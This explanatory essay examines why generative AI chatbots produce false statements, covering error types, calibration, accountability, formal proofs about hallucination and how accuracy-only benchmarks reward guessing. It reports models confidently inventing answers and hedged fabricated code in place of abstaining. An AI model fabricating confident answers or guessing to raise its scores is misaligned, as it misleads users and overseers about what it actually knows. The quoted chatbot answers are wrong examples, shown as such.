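# Why generative AI keeps making errors, and who is accountable for them

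## What counts as an error, and what it means to answer for one

Generative AI systems are programs that produce new text, images or code in response to a request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of text and use them to compose answers. Millions of people consult these chatbots for facts and advice. Most of their answers are fluent and many are right, but some are false, and a false answer usually reads just like a true one.

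On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, as they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered that the letters can mean different things but that one of the most common meanings is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that this fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. A reader can see a problem with the fund's name because its initials don't spell PGGB, but the other two answers contain no such clue. None of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters, as a reliable human assistant would.

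A wrong acronym does little harm, but the same failure has turned up where it does more. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, lists invented citations in legal filings and passages that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper made up in transcripts of medical conversations. Error rates have dropped substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but somebody still has to deal with the errors that remain.

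### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on "Paris". After "PGGB stands for", a model without the relevant fact may spread the probability thinly over many words, but the program still picks one. Once it has picked "Polynomial", "Gaussian" becomes more likely to follow, and the program continues until the phrase is complete.

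The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across a large collection of text and adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual text more probable. Any factual information the model retains is in those parameters, not in a separate table of facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that this makes a neural network less reliable than a simple database of, for example, publication titles. According to their analysis, pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even when the training text contains none.

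Developers then post-train the model, using example answers, human ratings and automatic scores to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and sometimes declines requests. A company that puts the model into a product can also connect it to a search engine or other tools.

### Four kinds of error

The PGGB answers are false statements about the world. To catch one, a reader needs a fact from outside the conversation.

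An error is easier to check when the answer contradicts a supplied document. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) gives the example of an article in which the US Food and Drug Administration approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a machine summary in which the agency rejects it. A reader can find the mistake by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about vaccines. Cossio calls the two standards factuality (whether an answer is true) and faithfulness (whether it matches the input), and an answer can meet one while failing the other. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, drew on a real page, an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers", and presented it as fact.

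Generative AI also cites sources that do not exist, giving a plausible author, title, journal and year for a work nobody wrote. Strictly speaking, this is one more false statement about the world, but it deserves separate treatment because readers use citations to check everything else. Kalai and colleagues observe that published works are mentioned repeatedly on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so a model should have plenty of chances to learn them, yet references have been a prominent source of fabrication. How often it happens depends a good deal on the subject. Shao cites one test, on scientific topics with a broad consensus, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented, and calls the evidence episodic. A real source may still not support the claim, so checking a citation means checking both that the source exists (reference grounding) and that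 it contains the claim (content grounding).

A reasoning error is an invalid or miscalculated step, and it can occur even when every starting fact is correct. Counting the letters in a word is the standard small example. The question contains all the information needed, but the model receives the word as tokens, which are a poor format for counting letters. A long calculation can go wrong at any step and still reach a true conclusion by luck, so checking only the final answer will miss some of these errors. One answer can also contain several kinds of error. The Claude reply about the fund, for example, was factually false and also got the spelling wrong.

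Most of these errors are usually called "hallucinations", a word quite a few researchers dislike. In medicine, as Cossio notes, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experience when it answers a question. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for statements by brain-damaged patients that do not fit their own history. Some philosophers argue for "bullshit", on the ground that the program is indifferent to truth.

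*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds. In a confabulation, the model keeps giving the wrong answer even when the wording of the prompt, the random seed, or the amount of randomness in choosing tokens is changed. One cause is that the information was never in the training data. In a "semantic illusion", the model has the relevant information but still gives the wrong answer. The distinction is useful for repairing a model, since missing information and misused information need different remedies. It is less useful to a reader who has only a single answer, because telling the two apart requires running the question again under other conditions.

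Research and benchmarks still use the word "hallucination", which does no harm if it is defined by the output alone, as a plausible, confidently stated falsehood or a claim that its cited source does not support. This definition keeps reasoning errors in a separate category. Cossio's taxonomy also counts logical inconsistencies and even "ethical violations" as hallucinations, which makes the term so broad that it means little more than "bad output".

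### Abstention and calibration

A model that lacks an answer can abstain by replying "I don't know" or asking for more context. Whether it should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence each and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only 60 are right and underconfident if 95 are. Wording can also convey confidence without a number. For example, an answer that begins "PGGB most commonly stands for" implies considerable confidence.

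Kalai and colleagues use the traditional comparison with a weather forecaster. The weakest test of calibration requires the average forecast to match the share of days on which it rained. The strictest requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on for every level. A forecaster in a town where it rains on three days out of ten could pass both tests by announcing 30% every morning. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. So calibration is not the same as accuracy. It also doesn't show which answers are wrong. In the example above, all 100 answers have the same 80% confidence, although 20 of them are false.

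Calibration does make it possible to decide sensibly when to abstain. Answering all 100 questions yields 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while abstaining on all of them avoids the 20 errors but loses the 80 right answers. Kalai and colleagues contrast acronyms, where that loss is too great, with the load limit of an elevator, where it may well be worth accepting.

Current models abstain less often than they should. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil, because they called for something theoretically impossible or something that sounded real but did not exist. All 17 models failed most often by confidently fabricating an answer. Sometimes a model signalled that something was wrong but went ahead anyway. These hedged answers made up 4% of the hallucinations of the two oldest models and 29% of those of the three models that hallucinated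 least. The trend across all 17 models is in the same direction but statistically weak (rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.06). Hedging still falls short of abstaining, because the user receives the made-up code with a warning that is easy to skip.

### Causing an error, answering for it and paying for it

Epistemic accountability for a claim means being open to challenge on it and having to give grounds for it, correct it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences. People often use "responsibility" for all of these, and also for having caused the error, which is a separate matter.

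Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes answerability from liability with the example of a damaged car. A driver tells the owner of a parked car that he has run into it. The owner may not blame him yet, but he is answerable to her: she can expect an explanation, and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks away. His explanation determines whether he is also liable, which in Duff's sense means open to blame or conviction. He is not liable if he swerved to avoid a child, or if his steering failed although he had looked after the car properly. He is liable if he was not paying attention, or swerved to avoid a snail. If an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel, his body and his car would still be among the causes of the damage, but he would not be answerable for it as something he did.

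Duff also holds that moral answerability is strict, meaning that people owe an explanation even for harm they cause by blameless accident. Shao stresses that hallucinations arise without any intent to deceive, and a company can often truthfully add that it did not foresee the chatbot's particular answer. On Duff's account, the company can include both points in its explanation, but neither excuses it from giving one. The steering example suggests that the next question would be whether the company had taken proper care of a machine it knew could fail.

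Duff writes about criminal law and blame, but philosophers of language make a similar distinction for claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion describes two accounts of what speakers take on when they assert something. For Charles Sanders Peirce, they expose themselves to penalties if the claim turns out false and they have no sufficient excuse, which is close to liability. For Robert Brandom and John MacFarlane, they commit themselves to giving grounds when someone appropriately challenges the claim, which is close to answerability. MacFarlane also lets speakers withdraw the claim or pass the challenge on to another person whose word they relied on. The accounts are compatible, and John Searle seems to accept both. Liability for a false claim need not involve a court and can be a payment, a professional sanction or a loss of standing.

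None of this works unless people can hold the source of a claim to account in practice. In *Traditional sources can be questioned, traced, and evaluated; generative AI cannot*, Michael Rowe, who writes on education in the health professions, identifies three features that make this possible. People can question the source, as when a student asks a teacher to justify a claim and the teacher has to defend it or take it back. They can trace its claims to the evidence. The source also has a track record, and can lose its reputation if it keeps making errors.

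The title's "cannot" is too strong. A chatbot will respond to "How do you know?", some chatbots link to web pages, and published test results give a model something like a record. But each of these is weaker than it looks. Chatbots tend to agree with users who contradict them, even when the original answer was correct. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, add that a model's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story attached to an answer that was already fixed. They want systems to supply an audit trail instead, showing the evidence used, how conflicting evidence was weighed, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. They also make the comparison with people fairer by noting that human experts are credible partly because of peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty. A lone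 expert without those institutions would be much harder to trust.

Who, then, answers for "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth"? The causes are spread widely, over the training, the design of the product and a question consisting of four letters without context. Nobody is liable, since the researchers were running a test and lost nothing. But suppose a grant writer copies the phrase into an application and a reviewer asks where it comes from. The writer made the claim and has to answer for it. She may reply that she got it from ChatGPT, which is an attempt at MacFarlane's second way out, and it succeeds only if there is someone at the other end to take the challenge. The candidates are:

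- the user, here the grant writer, who asked the question and repeated the answer to others;
- the checker, such as a colleague or editor who read the application before it went out;
- the evaluator, who designs the tests by which developers compare models, and who may have counted "I don't know" as a failure;
- the deployer, who offers the model to the public and decides what tools and warnings come with it;
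- the developer, who trained the model (OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, but an airline that puts another firm's model on its website is only a deployer);
- the machine itself.

The last of these is the most contested. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot take responsibility for what they say, so a chatbot's output gives anyone a reason to believe something only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. The philosophy article *AI assertion* holds that a speaker can assert something only if those who deal with the speaker can sanction the speaker. Several people or companies can be answerable at once, for different things. The grant writer can be answerable for repeating a phrase she had not checked, and OpenAI for a product that called that phrase one of the most common meanings.

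## How training on text produces false statements

A developer's share of the responsibility for an error like "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" begins with pretraining. In a proof that assumes every training text is true, Kalai and colleagues show that the model still produces falsehoods. They accept that bad data also causes errors, since a model that learns to imitate web text will imitate its conspiracy theories, outdated figures and mistakes.

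The proof takes some care because it is easy to think of models that never err. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites a random training text, if all the training texts are true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, that both programs fail at pretraining's task, which is to approximate the distribution of text, or how probable each possible text is. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would make no errors either, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The argument is therefore about models that approximate the distribution from a large but finite collection of texts.

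### Turning a generator into a classifier

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them false ones picked at random. The task is to sort the true from the false. Any language model can do this after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text with a probability above some cut-off counts as valid, and everything else counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues call this the "Is-It-Valid" problem, and their Theorem 1 ties a model's false output to its sorting mistakes:

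$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $V$ is the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of erroneous ones, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are their sizes. Both contain only plausible texts, not gibberish.
- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model is in $E$.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the half-and-half pile that the model sorts wrongly when the cut-off is $1/|E|$.
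- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and the total probability those same texts have in the training distribution.

If $\delta$ is small and there are many more ways to be wrong than right, the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

To see why, suppose first that a false text lies above the cut-off. It makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the pile, because the false half contains $|E|$ texts in equal shares. But the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$. So it adds at least twice as much to the rate of false output as to the rate of sorting mistakes.

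Now suppose some true texts lie below the cut-off. True texts have half their usual weight in the pile, so the probability of these texts in the training distribution is twice the rate of this kind of sorting mistake. The total probability a calibrated model puts below the cut-off is within $\delta$ of the training distribution's. At most $|V|$ true texts lie there, and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so their total is at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest must go to false texts. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

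An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. For 1,000 people, there are 365,000 statements of the form "X's birthday is on date D", of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false. A model with no information gives each statement a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the model classifies every statement as false and gets exactly half the pile wrong. The bound doubles this error rate to 1, then subtracts 1/364 and $\delta$, which is zero because no statement is above the cut-off. The resulting floor is 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

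This argument depends on $\delta$ being small, and Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining makes it small. The standard training loss is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. If the texts above the cut-off have too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above one, and rescaling the rest so the total stays at one, would reduce the loss. The size of $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so if training has run until rescaling no longer reduces the loss, $\delta$ is close to zero. The same bound applies to any method that fits a distribution to text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time, which counts against the popular view that hallucination is just what autocomplete does.

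### Facts that appear only once

The theorem implies errors only where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to recognise misspellings and rarely produces them. It can't learn to recognise wrong birthdays this way, because birthdays follow no pattern. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

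For such arbitrary facts, Theorem 3 gives a floor that depends on how often facts recur in the training data. The relevant quantity is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

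where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to a question $c$, and the minimum is over all questions. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20% of them one-offs, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. Suppose also that the model is perfectly calibrated, so $\delta$ is zero. The first correction is $2/364$, or about 0.0055, and the second is $(35 + 6 \times 18.42)/10{,}000$, or about 0.0146, where 18.42 is the natural logarithm of 100 million. The floor on the error rate is therefore 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues round this kind of result to "at least 20%", which is fair for very large collections, but the corrections matter for smaller ones. With one million examples, the same formula gives a floor of 7.7%, and with 100,000 it gives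 a negative number, so it sets no minimum error rate.

The proof allows a model to memorise facts that appear only once in training. The errors come from facts that never appeared, and the one-offs are used to estimate how many of those there are. An example picked at random from the collection has a 20% chance of being a one-off, in which case its subject appears nowhere in the rest. So about one in five new examples will concern someone absent from the training data. The share of such examples is known as the missing mass, and this way of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing.

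The supplement to the 2026 paper completes the argument by treating the birthdays of unseen people as if they were drawn at random after training. This doesn't change the mathematics, because training contains no information about those birthdays. No matter how the model sorts statements about an unseen person, it will on average get half of that person's share of the pile wrong. Doubling this error, as in Theorem 1, gives the whole missing mass.

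A calibrated model can come close to this floor. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen. For everyone else, it either abstains, as often as the training text would have done, or picks a random date. In the example above, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is between 18% and about 20.1%.

This learner also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. Writers abstain based on what they themselves know, so a model that imitates them learns how often people express ignorance about a subject but learns nothing about the gaps in its own training. For example, an obituary writer knows when the person was born and includes the date, so a model that faithfully imitates obituaries will also give a date, even when it doesn't know the right one.

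A model that abstained on every unseen person would make no errors in the example. The formula permits this because $\delta$ would rise to about 0.20 and cancel the floor. Kalai and colleagues accept the consequence that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. Here, calibration is measured by $\delta$, which compares the model's output with the distribution of its training text. The calibration that helps a model decide when to abstain is the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. A model can depart from the training distribution by saying "I don't know" far more often than people do, and still be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

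For simplicity, the theorem assumes that correct answers are random and independent across questions, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption about users unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher when it doesn't hold. People who look up their great-uncle, for instance, are asking about someone the training text hardly mentions.

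### Capitals, letters and references

Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is about zero, and so is the floor. A floor of zero means the theorem doesn't imply that models must make errors, but it doesn't guarantee good answers either. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Chatbots miscount letters for a different reason. "DEEPSEEK" contains one D, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, and other chatbots answered as high as seven. A model can find the answer with a simple rule, without having seen it before, but it receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues classify this as a poor model, meaning one that represents the problem badly. They note that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. If the two models had similar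 training data, a missing fact can't explain the difference.

The same effect can be calculated exactly for trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from only the two words before it. Such a model might have to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model has to treat them alike. If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and more training text will not help.

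The one-off bound doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because published works are mentioned so often that their singleton rate should be low. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which is from 2001, three chatbots gave three different wrong titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They correctly reply that a surplus of errors can't contradict a lower bound, and suggest that poor representation could be the cause, as in letter counting. That may be right, but it is still a conjecture, because they don't measure how often references recur in training data or test whether the errors come from poor representation or missing facts.

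### Testing the bound

The one-off bound can be tested by experiment. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often individual statements repeated. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

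Without a correction for miscalibration, the bound would put the second figure at 100%. But it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of one-offs, so the results are consistent with the bound, though they don't confirm it exactly. Miao and Kearns say the coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets, so they tested the direction of the relationship, not the inequality itself.

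They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. This time they also deliberately raised miscalibration by repeating a few of the training examples many times. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut false statements by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. That fits the theory that more miscalibration allows fewer errors. In the GPT-2 models, however, the same late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

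The study by Miao and Kearns is the main experimental support that Kalai and colleagues cite, but it is only partly independent. It lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and affiliations of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and it thanks both men for helpful discussions. This doesn't make the results wrong, and anyone can train a bigram model to test them. The larger limitation is that Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small models on synthetic biographies, so we can't safely infer how much of a frontier model's error rate comes from one-off facts.

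### Errors that no computer program can avoid

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They ignore probabilities and treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes a string of text and always returns another. They assume that a computable function $f$ gives the only correct output for each input, and that the model learns only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. They say a model hallucinates if, however many examples it has seen, it still gets at least one input wrong.

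Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number the models in a given list, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and number all possible questions. They then define a "truth" that every model in the list gets wrong on at least one question. The correct answer to question 1 is anything other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 is anything other than model 2's reply, and so on down the list. A program can produce these answers by running each model on its question and changing the reply, so this truth is computable.

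The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question differs from the replies of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 50 is then wrong about question 50 and the infinitely many questions after it. The argument also works for a list that contains a single model, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no computable model, however it is built, can be free of hallucination.

The proof's weak point is that it chooses the truth after the model is fixed, specifically to contradict that model. It therefore establishes that no model could be right in every conceivable world, which is a much weaker claim than that a particular model must be wrong about ours. Xu and colleagues address this gap by saying that their formal world is part of the real one. But the same reasoning applies to any program that turns text into text, including a pocket calculator, and few people would say that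 calculators hallucinate. The definition of hallucination is also so broad that, taken literally, it includes "I don't know" whenever that isn't the one correct output.

Xu and colleagues make a stronger case about problems that take too long to compute. Listing every string of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet means writing $2^n$ strings, over a billion for $n = 30$. A model whose computing time grows only as a power of the input length can't list them all once $n$ is large enough, no matter how well it was trained. This limit applies to real models, but it has little to do with the errors people usually complain about. Recalling a birthday or an acronym takes hardly any computation, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power.

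A model can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. If it failed only on inputs longer than any book, it would fail on infinitely many inputs, but no user would ever notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues make this point in the title of their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), and add in the subtitle that "innate" inevitability cannot explain the practical problems. Some surveys have been less careful. Cossio presents the theorems of Xu and colleagues as proof that real models will always hallucinate, and recommends that the field stop trying to eliminate hallucinations.

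### Validity against breadth

Other proofs concern the range of what a model can produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises two: Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas's *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025). Here a "language" is a set of valid strings, which the model has to learn from examples. The proofs show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or suffer "mode collapse", meaning that it leaves out some valid ones.

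Suppose a model has seen the examples 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the valid set is either the powers of two or all the even numbers. If the model produces only powers of two, it will be right in both cases, but it will never produce 6 or 10, even if they are valid. If it also produces 6, it covers more of the even numbers but risks being wrong. A 6 in the training data would show that the valid set is the even numbers. As more examples appear without a 6, the powers of two become more likely, but the examples never prove that the set is limited to them.

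People value chatbots mainly for their breadth. They ask for new sentences about new combinations of things, and a model that kept to what it had already seen would be little better than a search engine. But developers have to choose between a model that makes false statements and one that lacks breadth, and they can decide based on which failing they mind more.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

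Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. Their counterexample is a simple program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. It will give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it will never hallucinate.

Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody would want this program in place of a chatbot, and they restrict their claim to "useful" models, which must eventually answer something outside their training data. They concede that a model that never answers cannot hallucinate, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. But once it answers an unseen question, there is some formal world in which the answer is wrong. The same is true of anyone who draws a conclusion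 from incomplete evidence. Xu and colleagues also concede that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on external knowledge, as chatbots with search engines and databases now do.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that abstaining prevents false answers, and neither claims that a program can answer every possible question correctly. The claim that "hallucination is inevitable" is true of a system that has to answer everything and of a calibrated base model faced with enough one-off facts, but not of every system a company might build. Abstaining does inevitably lose some correct answers. How many depends on how well the system can tell its good guesses from its bad ones, which none of these proofs measures.

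A developer could fairly excuse a base model's mistakes about obscure birthdays as mathematically inevitable, but that excuse doesn't cover the decision to sell a product that answers such questions with a confident date. Developers change base models a great deal before release, and those changes can break the calibration that the one-off bound depends on. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Once training has moved a model that far from imitating text, the theorem no longer implies that it must guess. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom wrote the 2025 version at OpenAI, think the model keeps guessing because developers score it in a way that rewards guesses.

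## How accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Developers usually compare models by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which counts "I don't know" as a failure. Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 people about whom the models have no information. A model that always abstains will score zero, while one that always answers "10 September" will be right about ten times and wrong about 3,640 times, and so rank higher. Its accuracy score doesn't show whether the remaining responses were false statements or abstentions.

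Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. At least one of the plausible answers must be correct, so their chances of being correct add up to at least one. Since the list of plausible answers is finite, at least one of them has a chance above zero of earning the point, while abstaining always scores zero. The proof assumes that the correct answer isn't itself an abstention, so it doesn't cover questions that nobody could answer from the information given.

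Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores affect how chatbots behave because developers use the scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so a method that makes a model more honest but lowers its accuracy is hard to adopt. This argument about incentives is plausible, but they don't measure how much a developer's choice of test increases guessing in the finished model. In OpenAI's 2025 post about the work, they also say that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

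### The confidence threshold

The obvious fix is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)L$$

by giving it. This is more than the zero for abstaining exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the penalty makes all the difference:

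| Penalty $L$ | Threshold | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.40 − 1.80 = −1.40 | abstain |

The break-even penalty for this answer is two-thirds of a point. The top row shows plain accuracy, which has a threshold of zero, so any guess is worth making.

A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. With $L = 3$, the equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four gives the original scores of 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

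Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues trace the idea in machine learning to a 1970 paper. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists the $L = 1$ rule as "effective reliability", a score that counts how many more questions a system answers correctly than incorrectly. The new part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal is that the question itself should state the rule, which they call an open rubric. Students know how an exam treats wrong answers and guess accordingly, but a model usually gets only the question, and the evaluator applies any penalty afterwards.

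### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked how common accuracy scoring is by looking at four leaderboards in mid-2025 and the ten benchmarks behind them. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for "I don't know". Some, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without that option. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real software problems, and a faulty fix gets the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find one.

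The exception is WildBench, in which a model scores replies to real users' requests out of ten, but even there "I don't know" earns little credit. The instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. A model that follows them could easily score an honest "I don't know" below a partly invented answer.

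Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, measures calibration as well as accuracy, but the calibration score doesn't penalise hallucination. A model that got every question wrong while stating 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. One of the leaderboards, HELM, draws on hundreds of tests, including some where the right answer is that nobody can tell. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who planted the bomb. But such tests don't appear on the leaderboard that HELM's website features first, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a few good tests of honesty can't outweigh the widely quoted accuracy scores.

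### A lower score for fewer errors

Accuracy can be misleading, as a test of two of OpenAI's smaller models shows. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They asked the questions first on their own, then with an instruction to make a best guess if unsure.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
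|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.08 points for each wrong answer, a twelfth of the credit for a right one, would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

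When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate. Its lower score on the plain questions therefore came from declining to answer, not from weaker knowledge. Declining was also reasonable, because guessing added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. This suggests that the model would have answered only about one in eleven of the declined questions correctly.

### An experiment with stated penalties

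Kalai and colleagues then asked whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a known remedy for hallucination. They used the same 4,326 questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For this remedy, the model answers each question twice, independently, and checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

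The researchers first asked plain questions, then added a sentence to each stating how much credit an abstention would earn, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell below gives the result without the remedy, then with it. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| | Correct, plain question | Wrong, plain question | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
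|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the remedy removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Most people would accept that, but a developer who looks only at accuracy sees it fall from 0.49 to 0.42 and has a reason to leave the remedy out. The same is true of the other three models. With a stated penalty of 1, all four models scored higher with the remedy, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

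The penalty is the main reason the scores favour the remedy. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer favoured it in all four cases, even when the models didn't know about the penalty, and on these figures a little over half a point would have been enough. Telling the models about the penalty also helps, because they adjust to it. Stating it in the question raised GPT-5's score at penalty 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 without any remedy, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

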